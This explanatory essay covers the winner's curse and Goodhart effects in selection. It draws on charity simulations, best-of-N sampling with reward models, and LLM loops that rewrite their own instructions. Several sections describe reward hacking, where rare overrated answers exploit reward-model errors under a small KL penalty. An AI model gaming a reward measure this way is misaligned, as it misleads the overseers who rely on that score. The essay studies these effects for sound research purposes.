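| Interventions compared | Average top estimate | Average true value of the chosen one | Average true value of the best one |
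|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 228 | 183 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 362 | 290 | 324 |
| 1,000,000 | 544 | 435 | 486 |

Widening the search from 30 interventions to a million raises the overestimate from 45 lives to 109, but the evaluator also saves 252 more lives. She gets about 89% of the best available result however long the list is.

Widening the search brings diminishing returns. Extending the list from 1,000 interventions to 10,000 adds about 55 lives, while extending it from 100,000 to a million adds about 43 and takes 900,000 more evaluations. Further searching can therefore stop being worth the effort even though it doesn't make the choice worse.

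Better estimates are often a cheaper way to improve the choice than a wider search. In March 2026, titotal extended the charity simulation with a riddle about a donor with $100 million and 30 interventions to choose from. The top-ranked intervention typically saves 85 lives per million dollars when the errors are 200 lives, and 181 when they are 50. The donor should therefore be willing to spend up to $53 million on research that reduces the errors from 200 to 50. To get the same improvement from a wider search, she would have to compare about 26,000 interventions instead of 30.

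A wider search also helps little if the extra options are nearly the same as those already on the list. titotal found that the benefit of ranking drops to zero as the interventions' true effects become perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 50, the best-looking of 30 interventions is only about 35 lives better than their average, and the best-looking of 1,000 is about 55 better.

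### When extreme errors are common

In a normal distribution, values become rare very quickly as they get further from the mean. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. The probability of a heavy-tailed error falls much more slowly. If the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, more than half of the errors above 400 are also above 500.

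Suppose an intervention has a score of 1,000 lives. If both distributions are normal, the most likely explanation is a compromise, with a true value of 800 and an error of 200. An error of 1,000 would be 20 standard deviations from the mean, which is far less likely than the two smaller deviations together. Now suppose the true values are still normal, but the probability density of the error falls with the fourth power of its size. Raising the error from 200 to 1,000 then divides its density by only 625, while raising the true value from 0 to 800 divides its density by e³², or about 80 trillion. A true value of 0 with an error of 1,000 is now more than a hundred billion times as likely as the compromise.

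The next table compares normal errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution of this kind (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). Both have a standard deviation of 50.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 167 |
| 300 | 240 | 223 |
| 400 | 320 | 197 |
| 500 | 400 | 115 |
| 600 | 480 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 42 |

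For moderate scores, the two columns hardly differ, so an evaluator who looked only at typical interventions might not notice which kind of error she had. Above about 350, the expected true value keeps falling toward the average as the score rises. Denrell and Liu found a similar reversal among top performers.

A counterpart to Efron's formula explains the decline. When the true values are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, the expected true value at a given score is −τ² times the slope of the log density of the scores. Very high scores are almost entirely error, so their density, like the errors' density, falls with the fourth power of the score, and the slope is −4/score. The expected true value is therefore about 40,000 divided by the score, or 40 lives at a score of 1,000 and 10 lives at a score of 4,000.

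A wider search makes such scores more likely to win, so it eventually makes the choice worse.

| Interventions compared | True value of the chosen one, normal errors | True value of the chosen one, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 183 | about 180 |
| 100 | 224 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 290 | about 170 |
| 10,000 | 344 | about 65 |
| 1,000,000 | 435 | about 12 |

With a million interventions and heavy-tailed errors, the highest estimate averages about 4,000 lives. An evaluator who knew the shape of the errors could instead choose an intervention with an estimate a little above 300. The wider search makes her choice worse only if she keeps choosing the highest estimate.

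### When exceptional options are common too

Heavy tails in the true values don't cause the same harm. titotal tested this by drawing the true effects from distributions with longer and longer tails while keeping the errors normal. The overestimate shrank until the top estimate matched the true effect fairly well, because the best intervention was usually so far ahead that errors couldn't change the order. Skewing the true effects to the right made little difference, since it hardly changed the shape of the upper tail.

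If true values and errors both have heavy tails, the relative size of the tails matters. Suppose both follow the three-degree distribution above, with a standard deviation of 100 for true values and 50 for errors. An extreme true value is then eight times as likely as an equally extreme error (the ratio of the spreads, cubed), so about eight out of nine extreme scores come from extreme true values. A wider search therefore keeps finding better interventions, and shrinking the top score to a small fraction of its size would be a serious mistake.

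Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of these results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider someone who accepts any option whose score is above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values, then as the threshold rises without limit, the expected true value of an accepted option falls all the way back to the average under three conditions.

- The true values have a finite average.
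- The errors are subexponential, which means that when two of them add up to something very large, one of the two is almost always responsible. Power laws and log-normal distributions have this property.
- Extreme true values are rarer than extreme errors by more than a linear factor. For some power p above 1, t^p times the chance of a true value above t, divided by the chance of an error above t, must approach zero.

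Kwa and his co-authors call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The expected true value instead grows without limit if the true values have no upper limit and the errors have very light tails. Tails are light enough if, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t. Normal errors have such tails.

Independent errors never make the chosen option worse, on average, than one picked at random, so the harm in the catastrophic case comes from the effort wasted on the search and from believing its forecast of the option's value.

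### When the errors depend on the true value

Both theorems require errors to be independent of the true values, not just unbiased. Kwa and his co-authors give a counterexample, restated here in terms of charities. The true effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator measures every intervention perfectly unless its true effect lies between −100 and 100, in which case her estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 200. Every estimate is unbiased and no error has a heavy tail.

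Mediocre interventions still make up most of the top of the list. About 97% of those scoring above 300 have a true effect between −100 and 100, and on average an intervention with such a score saves only about 34 lives. According to the paper, this average approaches zero as scores increase, but the correct limit is 100, because even among the badly measured interventions, the better ones are more likely to get an extreme score. The conclusion holds with either limit, since the search never finds the interventions that save 300 or 400 lives, even though the evaluator measures those perfectly.

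The result can also be worse than a random choice, as in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, where the harmful actions had the largest errors. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, there is probably some dependence of this kind in plans for AI safety research, because an ambitious plan could have larger effects, good or bad, and is also harder for people to evaluate. In other fields, the dependence could help. For example, a formal mathematical proof may be a very good answer and is also easy to check.

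titotal's experiments include a milder case in which the errors differ in size but not in any way related to the true effects. Their standard deviations ranged from 1 to 200 lives. The top estimate was typically 321 and the true effect 111. Splitting the money among several of the highest-ranked interventions lowered the number of lives saved in this case. It helped in another test, where a single intervention had a hidden error ten times as large as the others, because the donor no longer staked everything on the one most likely to be wrong.

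### Choosing the best of N answers

Language models allow a direct test because generating another option takes little computation. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The reward model is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score is an estimate of quality.

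Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to study this without asking people to judge every answer. They treated one reward model as the "gold" standard and used its preferences to train smaller proxy models. They then selected answers by proxy score and recorded the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, and for best-of-N they fitted the curve

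gain in gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. For best-of-N, this divergence is at most ln N − 1 + 1/N. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so if α were four times β, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

The ordinary optimizer's curse does not fully explain this curve. In the normal case above, the true value of the chosen option is almost exactly proportional to d, from 30 options to a million, which matches the α term alone. The β term, which eventually makes quality fall, requires errors that are heavy-tailed or related to true quality.

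### Are reward models' errors heavy-tailed?

Developers also train language models directly to get high scores from a reward model. They usually penalize KL divergence from the original model to limit the damage from errors in the scores. Kwa and his co-authors show why this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the original model's answers score above t. Retraining the model to give such answers with probability 10/t would raises its average score by more than 10. The KL divergence from the original would be about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. The model can therefore stay almost identical to the original and still get a high average score from very rare, greatly overrated answers. If the fraction were e^−t instead, the divergence would be about 10 for both values of t. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and the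 researchers don't claim that ordinary training would find it.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for sequences with extreme scores, but the best one scored only about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average by about 0.02 but would require 13 units of divergence, which is a large amount.

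This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed. But then independent errors could not explain the decline Gao and his co-authors observed. Kwa and his co-authors think the errors were probably not independent. An answer may have a large error because it has features that raise its score but that people don't like. Kwa's team also allows that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier study might have had them.

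### Where quality peaks

The best number of answers can be calculated from how quality varies with the proxy score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1. The highest of N percentiles has the density N × u^(N−1). If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the chosen answer's average quality is therefore the integral of q(u) × N × u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. At a peak, its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

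∫ q(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

In the illustration, q(u) is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), so quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the 100th. The chosen answer's average quality is proportional to N/[(N + 12)(N + 13)]. It is shown here on a scale where the best possible answer has quality 1.

| Number of answers | Average true quality of the chosen one |
|---|---|
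| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 or 13 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 156 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 156 answers, the user does no better than with one, and after that she does worse.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction once. They claim this for any bounded measure of quality, but it needs a further condition, such as q(u) having only one peak. Suppose answers are good (quality 1) between the 80th and 95th percentiles and again in the top millionth, and worthless everywhere else. Average quality is then 0.15 with one answer, 0.49 with ten, 0.01 with 10,000 and almost 1 with a hundred million, so it changes direction twice. A decline at one search size therefore doesn't prove that quality would never recover with a wider search, and steady improvement up to some size doesn't rule out a later decline.

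Their main experiment uses the gold-and-proxy design. They trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately made wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall in quality was more pronounced with wrong labels and more visible with less training data. Some proxies made the answers worse from the start, and in a few runs quality fell or stayed flat before rising at large N.

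A separate test with 60,000 summaries of one post reversed the proxy's ranking only for the top few percent, which was enough to make quality fall as N grew. If the reversal affects the top 5%, a set of 50 summaries contains at least one affected summary 92% of the time.

### What moves the peak

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the shape of the errors. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with a good answer is at most

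a/N + ε√N

The first term falls as the search widens, because a longer list is more likely to include a good answer. The quantity a is larger when the language model rarely produces good answers. In the second term, ε is the reward model's typical (root mean square) error on ordinary answers.

The √N arises because the chosen answer is one of the N, so its squared error can't exceed the sum of all N squared errors, which averages Nε². Its typical error is therefore at most ε√N.

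The sum of the two terms is smallest when N = (2a/ε)^(2/3). With a = 10 and ε = 0.01, N is about 159 answers. Dividing the reward model's error by ten would raise N to about 737. Making good answers ten times as rare would have the same effect, because finding one would take a wider search.

The guarantee is a worst-case bound. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does lose about ε√N in some cases, but it loses far less when the errors are well-behaved. With a million interventions and a typical error of 50 lives, the bound permits an error of up to 50,000 lives. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the average overestimate is 109 lives.

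They also tested best-of-N on questions with known answers, so they could measure true quality without a gold model. The next table shows the results for four language models (rows) and four reward models (columns) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy from taking a single answer to taking the one the reward model scored highest out of 8,192.

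| Language model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, accuracy rose at first as N grew, then fell until every language model was less accurate than it was with a single answer. The two largest reward models clearly improved every language model's accuracy, and with some of the combinations Huang and colleagues tested, accuracy kept rising over the whole range of N. On a harder set of mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 20% with OASST and more than doubled with either of the two largest reward models.

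Searching 8,192 answers can therefore help or harm, depending on the reward model that scores them. The reward models differ in both size and training, so we can't tell from the table which matters more. All these models are small by 2026 standards, and quality will peak at a different search size for other systems.

### What to measure for a given system

To tell whether a particular system benefits from a wider search, an evaluator needs to know the true quality of its highest-scoring answers. The average error on typical answers isn't enough, because the search rarely selects a typical answer. In a search through 10,000 answers, the winner ranks in the top ten-thousandth of all possible answers by score about 63% of the time, and almost always in the top thousandth.

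The evaluator could generate a million answers, rank them by score and verify the top thousand by the most reliable method she has. If average quality still rises toward the top of the ranking, searching 10,000 answers should beat searching 1,000. If it levels off, the wider search wastes computing time, and if it falls, she should stop earlier. Khalaf and colleagues' equation uses such measurements to calculate how many answers to search. She would have to repeat the measurements for different kinds of question, because quality can peak at a different point for each.

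To find out why quality falls, she would need each answer's error, which is its score minus its verified quality on the same scale. She could then check how much rarer errors become each time their size doubles. If errors above 400 are an eighth as common as errors above 200, and errors above 800 are an eighth as common as errors above 400, the tail follows a power law. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, the first ratio would be about one in 700 and the second would be practically zero. She should also check whether the answers with the largest errors are worse than average, because if they are, quality can fall even with a light tail.

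These measurements cover only the range she has sampled. The theorems describe unlimited searches, but a search through 10,000 answers depends very little on the shape of the tail beyond the top millionth. Someone who wants to search a billion answers has to measure the tail further out.

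## Do corrections improve decisions or only forecasts? Evidence from language models

In titotal's simulations of a single decision, shrinkage improved the choice as well as the forecast only when some estimates were less reliable than others. But a program that improves itself makes many decisions in a row, often with the same small test, and each choice affects its next options. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, examined whether corrections still help in that case.

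### A model that rewrites its own instructions

In their experiments, a language model tries to improve its own instruction for doing a task. Each round, or generation, has three steps.

1. The model sees its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. The program scores all four on a small selection set of test items.
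3. If the best new version scores higher than the current one, it becomes the current version. Otherwise nothing changes.

Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. Their loops ran for 20 generations and reused the same selection set throughout, as most such systems do. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each loop started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."

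The researchers also held out 600 items per task that were never used to make any choice. An instruction's accuracy on these items is close to its true value, so the researchers could compare it with the score the loop used.

In pilot runs, every rewrite was scored on the held-out items. On TREC, at least 75% of the first rewrites beat the one-sentence original. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. These later rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points, so the loop was mostly choosing among harmful options.

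### How much the best rewrite is overstated

Hu and Tang's model splits the error in each measured gain into two parts. All four rewrites share the error in the current version's score, which averages zero on a fresh selection set. Each rewrite also has an error of its own, with standard deviation e. If the true effects of the rewrites have a standard deviation of s and everything is normally distributed, the measured gain of the best-looking rewrite is too high by an average of

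(1 − w) × √(s² + e²) × 1.03, where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here w is the shrinkage factor, and 1.03 is the average maximum of four standard normal draws.

For the smaller model on TREC, s was 7.1 points after the first generation in the pilot runs. If a rewrite and the current version differ in correctness on about 15% of items, and half of the resulting error variance comes from the rewrite alone, then with 16 items e is √(0.075/16), or 6.8 points, and w is 0.52. The expected overstatement is 0.48 × 9.9 × 1.03, or about 4.9 points. With 256 items, it is 0.4 points.

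Greedy acceptance adds a second selection, as in the satisficer's curse, because the program keeps the best rewrite only if its measured gain is positive. Suppose a single rewrite is truly 10 points worse than the current version, and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 10 points. The program accepts the rewrite only if the error exceeds 10 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases, the error averages about 15 points.

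Hu and Tang compared the model's predictions, including the effect of this second selection, with results for changes that real loops accepted in their first generation. With 16 items, the measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. The averages are close partly because errors in both directions offset each other. On Banking77, for example, the model predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points and the actual figure was 12.9, though only four changes were accepted there.

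### The Bayes threshold

If most rewrites are harmful, a small measured gain is probably luck. The Bayesian rule is to accept a rewrite only if its posterior mean is above zero. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, V the measured gain and E the standard deviation of its total error. If the errors are independent, the condition is

μ + w(V − μ) > 0, where w is now s²/(s² + E²)

Solving for V gives the threshold

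V > −μ × E²/s²

In the pilot runs on TREC with the smaller model, μ was −9.4 points after the first generation. With 16 items and the same 15% disagreement, E² is 0.15/16, which makes E about 9.7 points. The threshold is therefore 9.4 × 93.8/50.4, or 17.5 points. One item is worth 6.25 points, so a rewrite has to answer at least three more items correctly than the current version, instead of the one more that greedy acceptance requires.

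With 256 items, the threshold falls to 1.1 points, which is again three items. The error variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, so in this model the required lead is the same number of items for a test of any size.

In the first generation, μ was +5.6 points and s was 8.6, so the formula gives a threshold of −7.1 points. By that threshold, a rewrite that scored slightly worse than the original would still be worth accepting. Hu and Tang's version of the rule, which allowed for the shared error, never accepted a measured loss.

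### What the loops gained

For their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses and their tests before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 were complete. They used new held-out items and ran each combination of model, task, rule and test size eight times. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

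| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final score too high by, 16 items | Final score too high by, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This drop in the gap was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so a developer who saw only the selection score would have thought the loop was working well.

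More test items also led to better choices on TREC, adding 10.5 points to the smaller model's gain and 6.4 to the larger one's. They made no clear difference on the other two tasks, where hardly any loop produced a real improvement.

### Stricter rules

The study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The Bayes rule took μ and s from the pilot runs. Select-then-confirm, a form of sample splitting, picked the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. The third rule required a statistically significant gain at the 5% level. With 16 items, the held-out gains were as follows.

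| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Bayes rule | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Significance test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On average, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. The significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, so it avoided harm on Banking77 but missed most of the gain on TREC. With 64 items, greedy acceptance again had the highest average gain over the four columns, at 9.3 points compared with 7.7 to 8.6 for the other rules.

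The Bayes rule did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. In the settings where they could compare the two rules, the Bayes rule gained 0.77 points more per decision than greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. With 128 items, its advantage had nearly disappeared.

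So the correction improved decisions made on fresh data, but this advantage disappeared over whole runs on a reused test.

### Lock-in

Hu and Tang suggest an explanation they call lock-in. An instruction with a lucky score becomes the current version, and every later rewrite has to beat that score on the same items.

Suppose the current version is right 60% of the time but, by luck, scored 75% on the selection set. A rewrite that is right 65% of the time will score 65% on average, so greedy acceptance will usually reject it even though it is better. It will also reject most harmful rewrites. The current version's lucky score already acts as a threshold, so adding an explicit one may mainly block real improvements.

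With 16 items, luck inflated the current version's score by an average of 13.6 points in the second half of the greedy runs. That is large enough for this to matter, since it is not far below the 17.5-point threshold calculated above. Later accepted changes were also overstated by only 5.2 points, whereas the model for fresh items predicted 9.7.

But the study did not isolate lock-in as the cause. A rewrite of an instruction that scored well by luck may share some of that luck, which would make the original's score easier to beat than it seems. The loops may also have run out of improvements. In pilot runs with 256 items, the share of rewrites that scored better than the current version fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share that was better by at least 1.8 points on the held-out items, about the smallest difference those items could detect, fell almost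 as fast, from 32% to 2.3%.

Drawing new selection items in every generation would remove the luck carried over from earlier generations. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs. The loops accepted twice as many changes but gained only 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when they reused the items. This fits the idea that lock-in protects greedy acceptance from harmful rewrites. However, the loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, and three runs are too few to settle the question.

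### A test that can stop early

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports better results for a strict rule. PACE runs the current version and one new version on the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and, on each remaining item, bets half of its current stake on the new version. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20.

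If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the average stake never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most one in 20, however often the program checks. But small improvements rarely pass. Even with no losses, the new version needs eight wins, because seven would raise the stake to only 1.5⁷, or about 17.1.

ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence that the program could remove. PACE accepted only that removal. Under greedy acceptance, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate items. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still reached the same final accuracy under both rules. PACE did better on average for the largest model, but the difference was within the variation among five runs. When the harmful sentence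 was milder, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy stayed the same. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their early runs, but it did not recur in the pre-registered study, where greedy acceptance with 16 items made only about two changes per run.

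Lock-in might explain part of this difference. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once and kept the result, so a lucky score was never corrected. If ZayxShawn's greedy loop rescored the current version in every round, random variation in the answers could have lowered a lucky score and made that version easier to replace.

PACE's guarantee also covers only one new version at a time. If a program tests 100 useless changes, it could still accept five of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee fails if the program first picks the best of several candidates or reuses items from earlier rounds.

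### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two existing tools for improving instructions. GEPA keeps a growing pool of programs, rewrites their instructions based on their mistakes, and returns the program with the best score on a validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start and searches it. In these tests, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The table compares the gain in validation score with the gain on 600 held-out items.

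| Tool and task | Validation gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Validation gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA figures are for runs of 1,000 evaluations, where one evaluation scores one program on one item. In longer runs on TREC, the overstatement with 16 items reached 26.5 points. The formula above had predicted about 14, perhaps because it ignores that GEPA also uses the validation set to decide which programs to develop further. (GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these results don't call their published gains into question.)

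With GEPA, the small validation set made the forecast much worse but did not make the choice worse. It also let GEPA test more programs. In runs of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA could compare 91 programs with 16 items each but only nine with 256. The larger set measured each program more accurately, but the true gain on TREC was about the same (18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256).

MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, so the comparison shows the value of accuracy more directly. On TREC, the larger set doubled the true gain but required 16 times as many evaluations.

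### Correcting the reported gain

A developer can correct the reported gain without changing how the program selects instructions. Hu and Tang reserve 64 items, never use them for selection, and score only the first and latest instructions on them. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 selection items uses to compare rewrites.

In loops with 16 items, the gain in selection score exceeded the true gain by 10.8 points on average, and the typical error was 15.5 points. Using reserved items removed the average error and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. Because this error is nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, the method works well for averages over many runs but can't show whether a single loop made progress. Measuring a gain of a few points in a single run would take a few hundred reserved items.

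Shrinking each accepted gain by the loop's own estimate of w needs no extra evaluations and brought the average error down to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first gains were real, and too little on the other tasks, because it can't detect an error that all the rewrites share.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a more elaborate method for reporting results after a search for better prompts. SIREN takes the search's shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a separate set of questions into two parts. It uses scores on the first part to set each prompt's weight, then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second part. It repeats this ten times and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

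In tests with eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, the highest score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.2 points of the reference value.

Most of that gap may not come from the winner's curse, though. With the settings Zhang and colleagues used, a prompt that is right 35% of the time gets a weight only 5% greater than one that is right 30% of the time. The reference value is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and a prompt that really is the best should exceed it. They acknowledge that differences from the reference can reflect a different target as well as error. They also chose a single winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, again over ten splits. The winner's score there was only 0.7 to 0.9 points below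 the naive one.

The choice of target can reverse a decision. With its default prompt, Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the mathematics questions correctly. After one search, the best prompt scored 21.4%, and winners chosen on half of the questions still scored 21.1% on the other half. SIREN's figure was 19.3%, which suggests keeping the default. That would be right for someone who picked prompts almost at random from the shortlist, but probably not for someone who used the best one.

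### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank language models by their scores on a shared set of tasks, so the top score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the overstatement with a bootstrap correction, which ranks the models again on thousands of random samples of the tasks. Scores on these samples are noisier because each sample is smaller than the full set, so the correction scales the measured overstatement down.

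They applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems had attempted 500 software engineering tasks. For 500 tasks, each sample has 268 draws, so the scaling factor is √(268/500), or 0.73. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered this by 0.9 points to 78.3%. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

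To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.4 points to 0.7.

The correction doesn't show which model is best, because it depends on a model's rank and not on whether the model got there by luck or ability. In the random samples from SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time and the third-placed system 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues group 13 systems into a top tier whose order can't be determined from the tasks.

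Correction can make a forecast more accurate without making the choice reliable, as a simulation with two models shows. One model solves 50% of tasks and the other 50.5%, and each attempts 500. Correction reduces the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.2 percentage points to 0.2, but the worse model still wins 43% of the time. If the models' results are independent, each would have to attempt about 80,000 tasks for the true gap to equal two standard errors. However, picking the worse model lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point.

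The method can also correct too much. When one of the two models was ten points better, there was almost nothing to correct, but the method still subtracted about 0.2 points.

### From small models to larger systems

The experiments on self-improvement used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Hu and Tang studied only instructions, on tasks with a fixed correct answer. They did not test programs that change their own code or carry out long tasks, and they make no claims about recursive self-improvement.

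The overstatement itself should carry over to larger models. The formula depends on the number of test items, the size of the errors and the spread of true effects, but not on model size, and the leaderboard study found inflated scores among much larger systems. The errors could be larger for agents whose success varies from one attempt to the next. If an agent solves each task half the time, two identical versions will differ on about half the tasks. On 16 tasks, the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of almost 18 points, compared with 9.7 in the TREC example.

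Stronger models didn't remove the problem in Hu and Tang's tests. Qwen3.5-4B gained more than the older models, but nearly all of the gain came from its first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction. When Hu and Tang started it from a good instruction, its selection score on 16 items rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points, both within the range of chance. So large apparent gains on a small test are especially doubtful once a system has made the easy improvements.

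It is less clear whether greedy acceptance would match stricter rules in larger systems. Its equal performance so far may depend on lock-in, which would be weaker if a system re-scored its current version or kept receiving new tasks. It also depends on counting only final accuracy. If every change needs review or could introduce a fault the test doesn't cover, a rule like PACE could be worth using even with no gain in accuracy, because it makes fewer changes.
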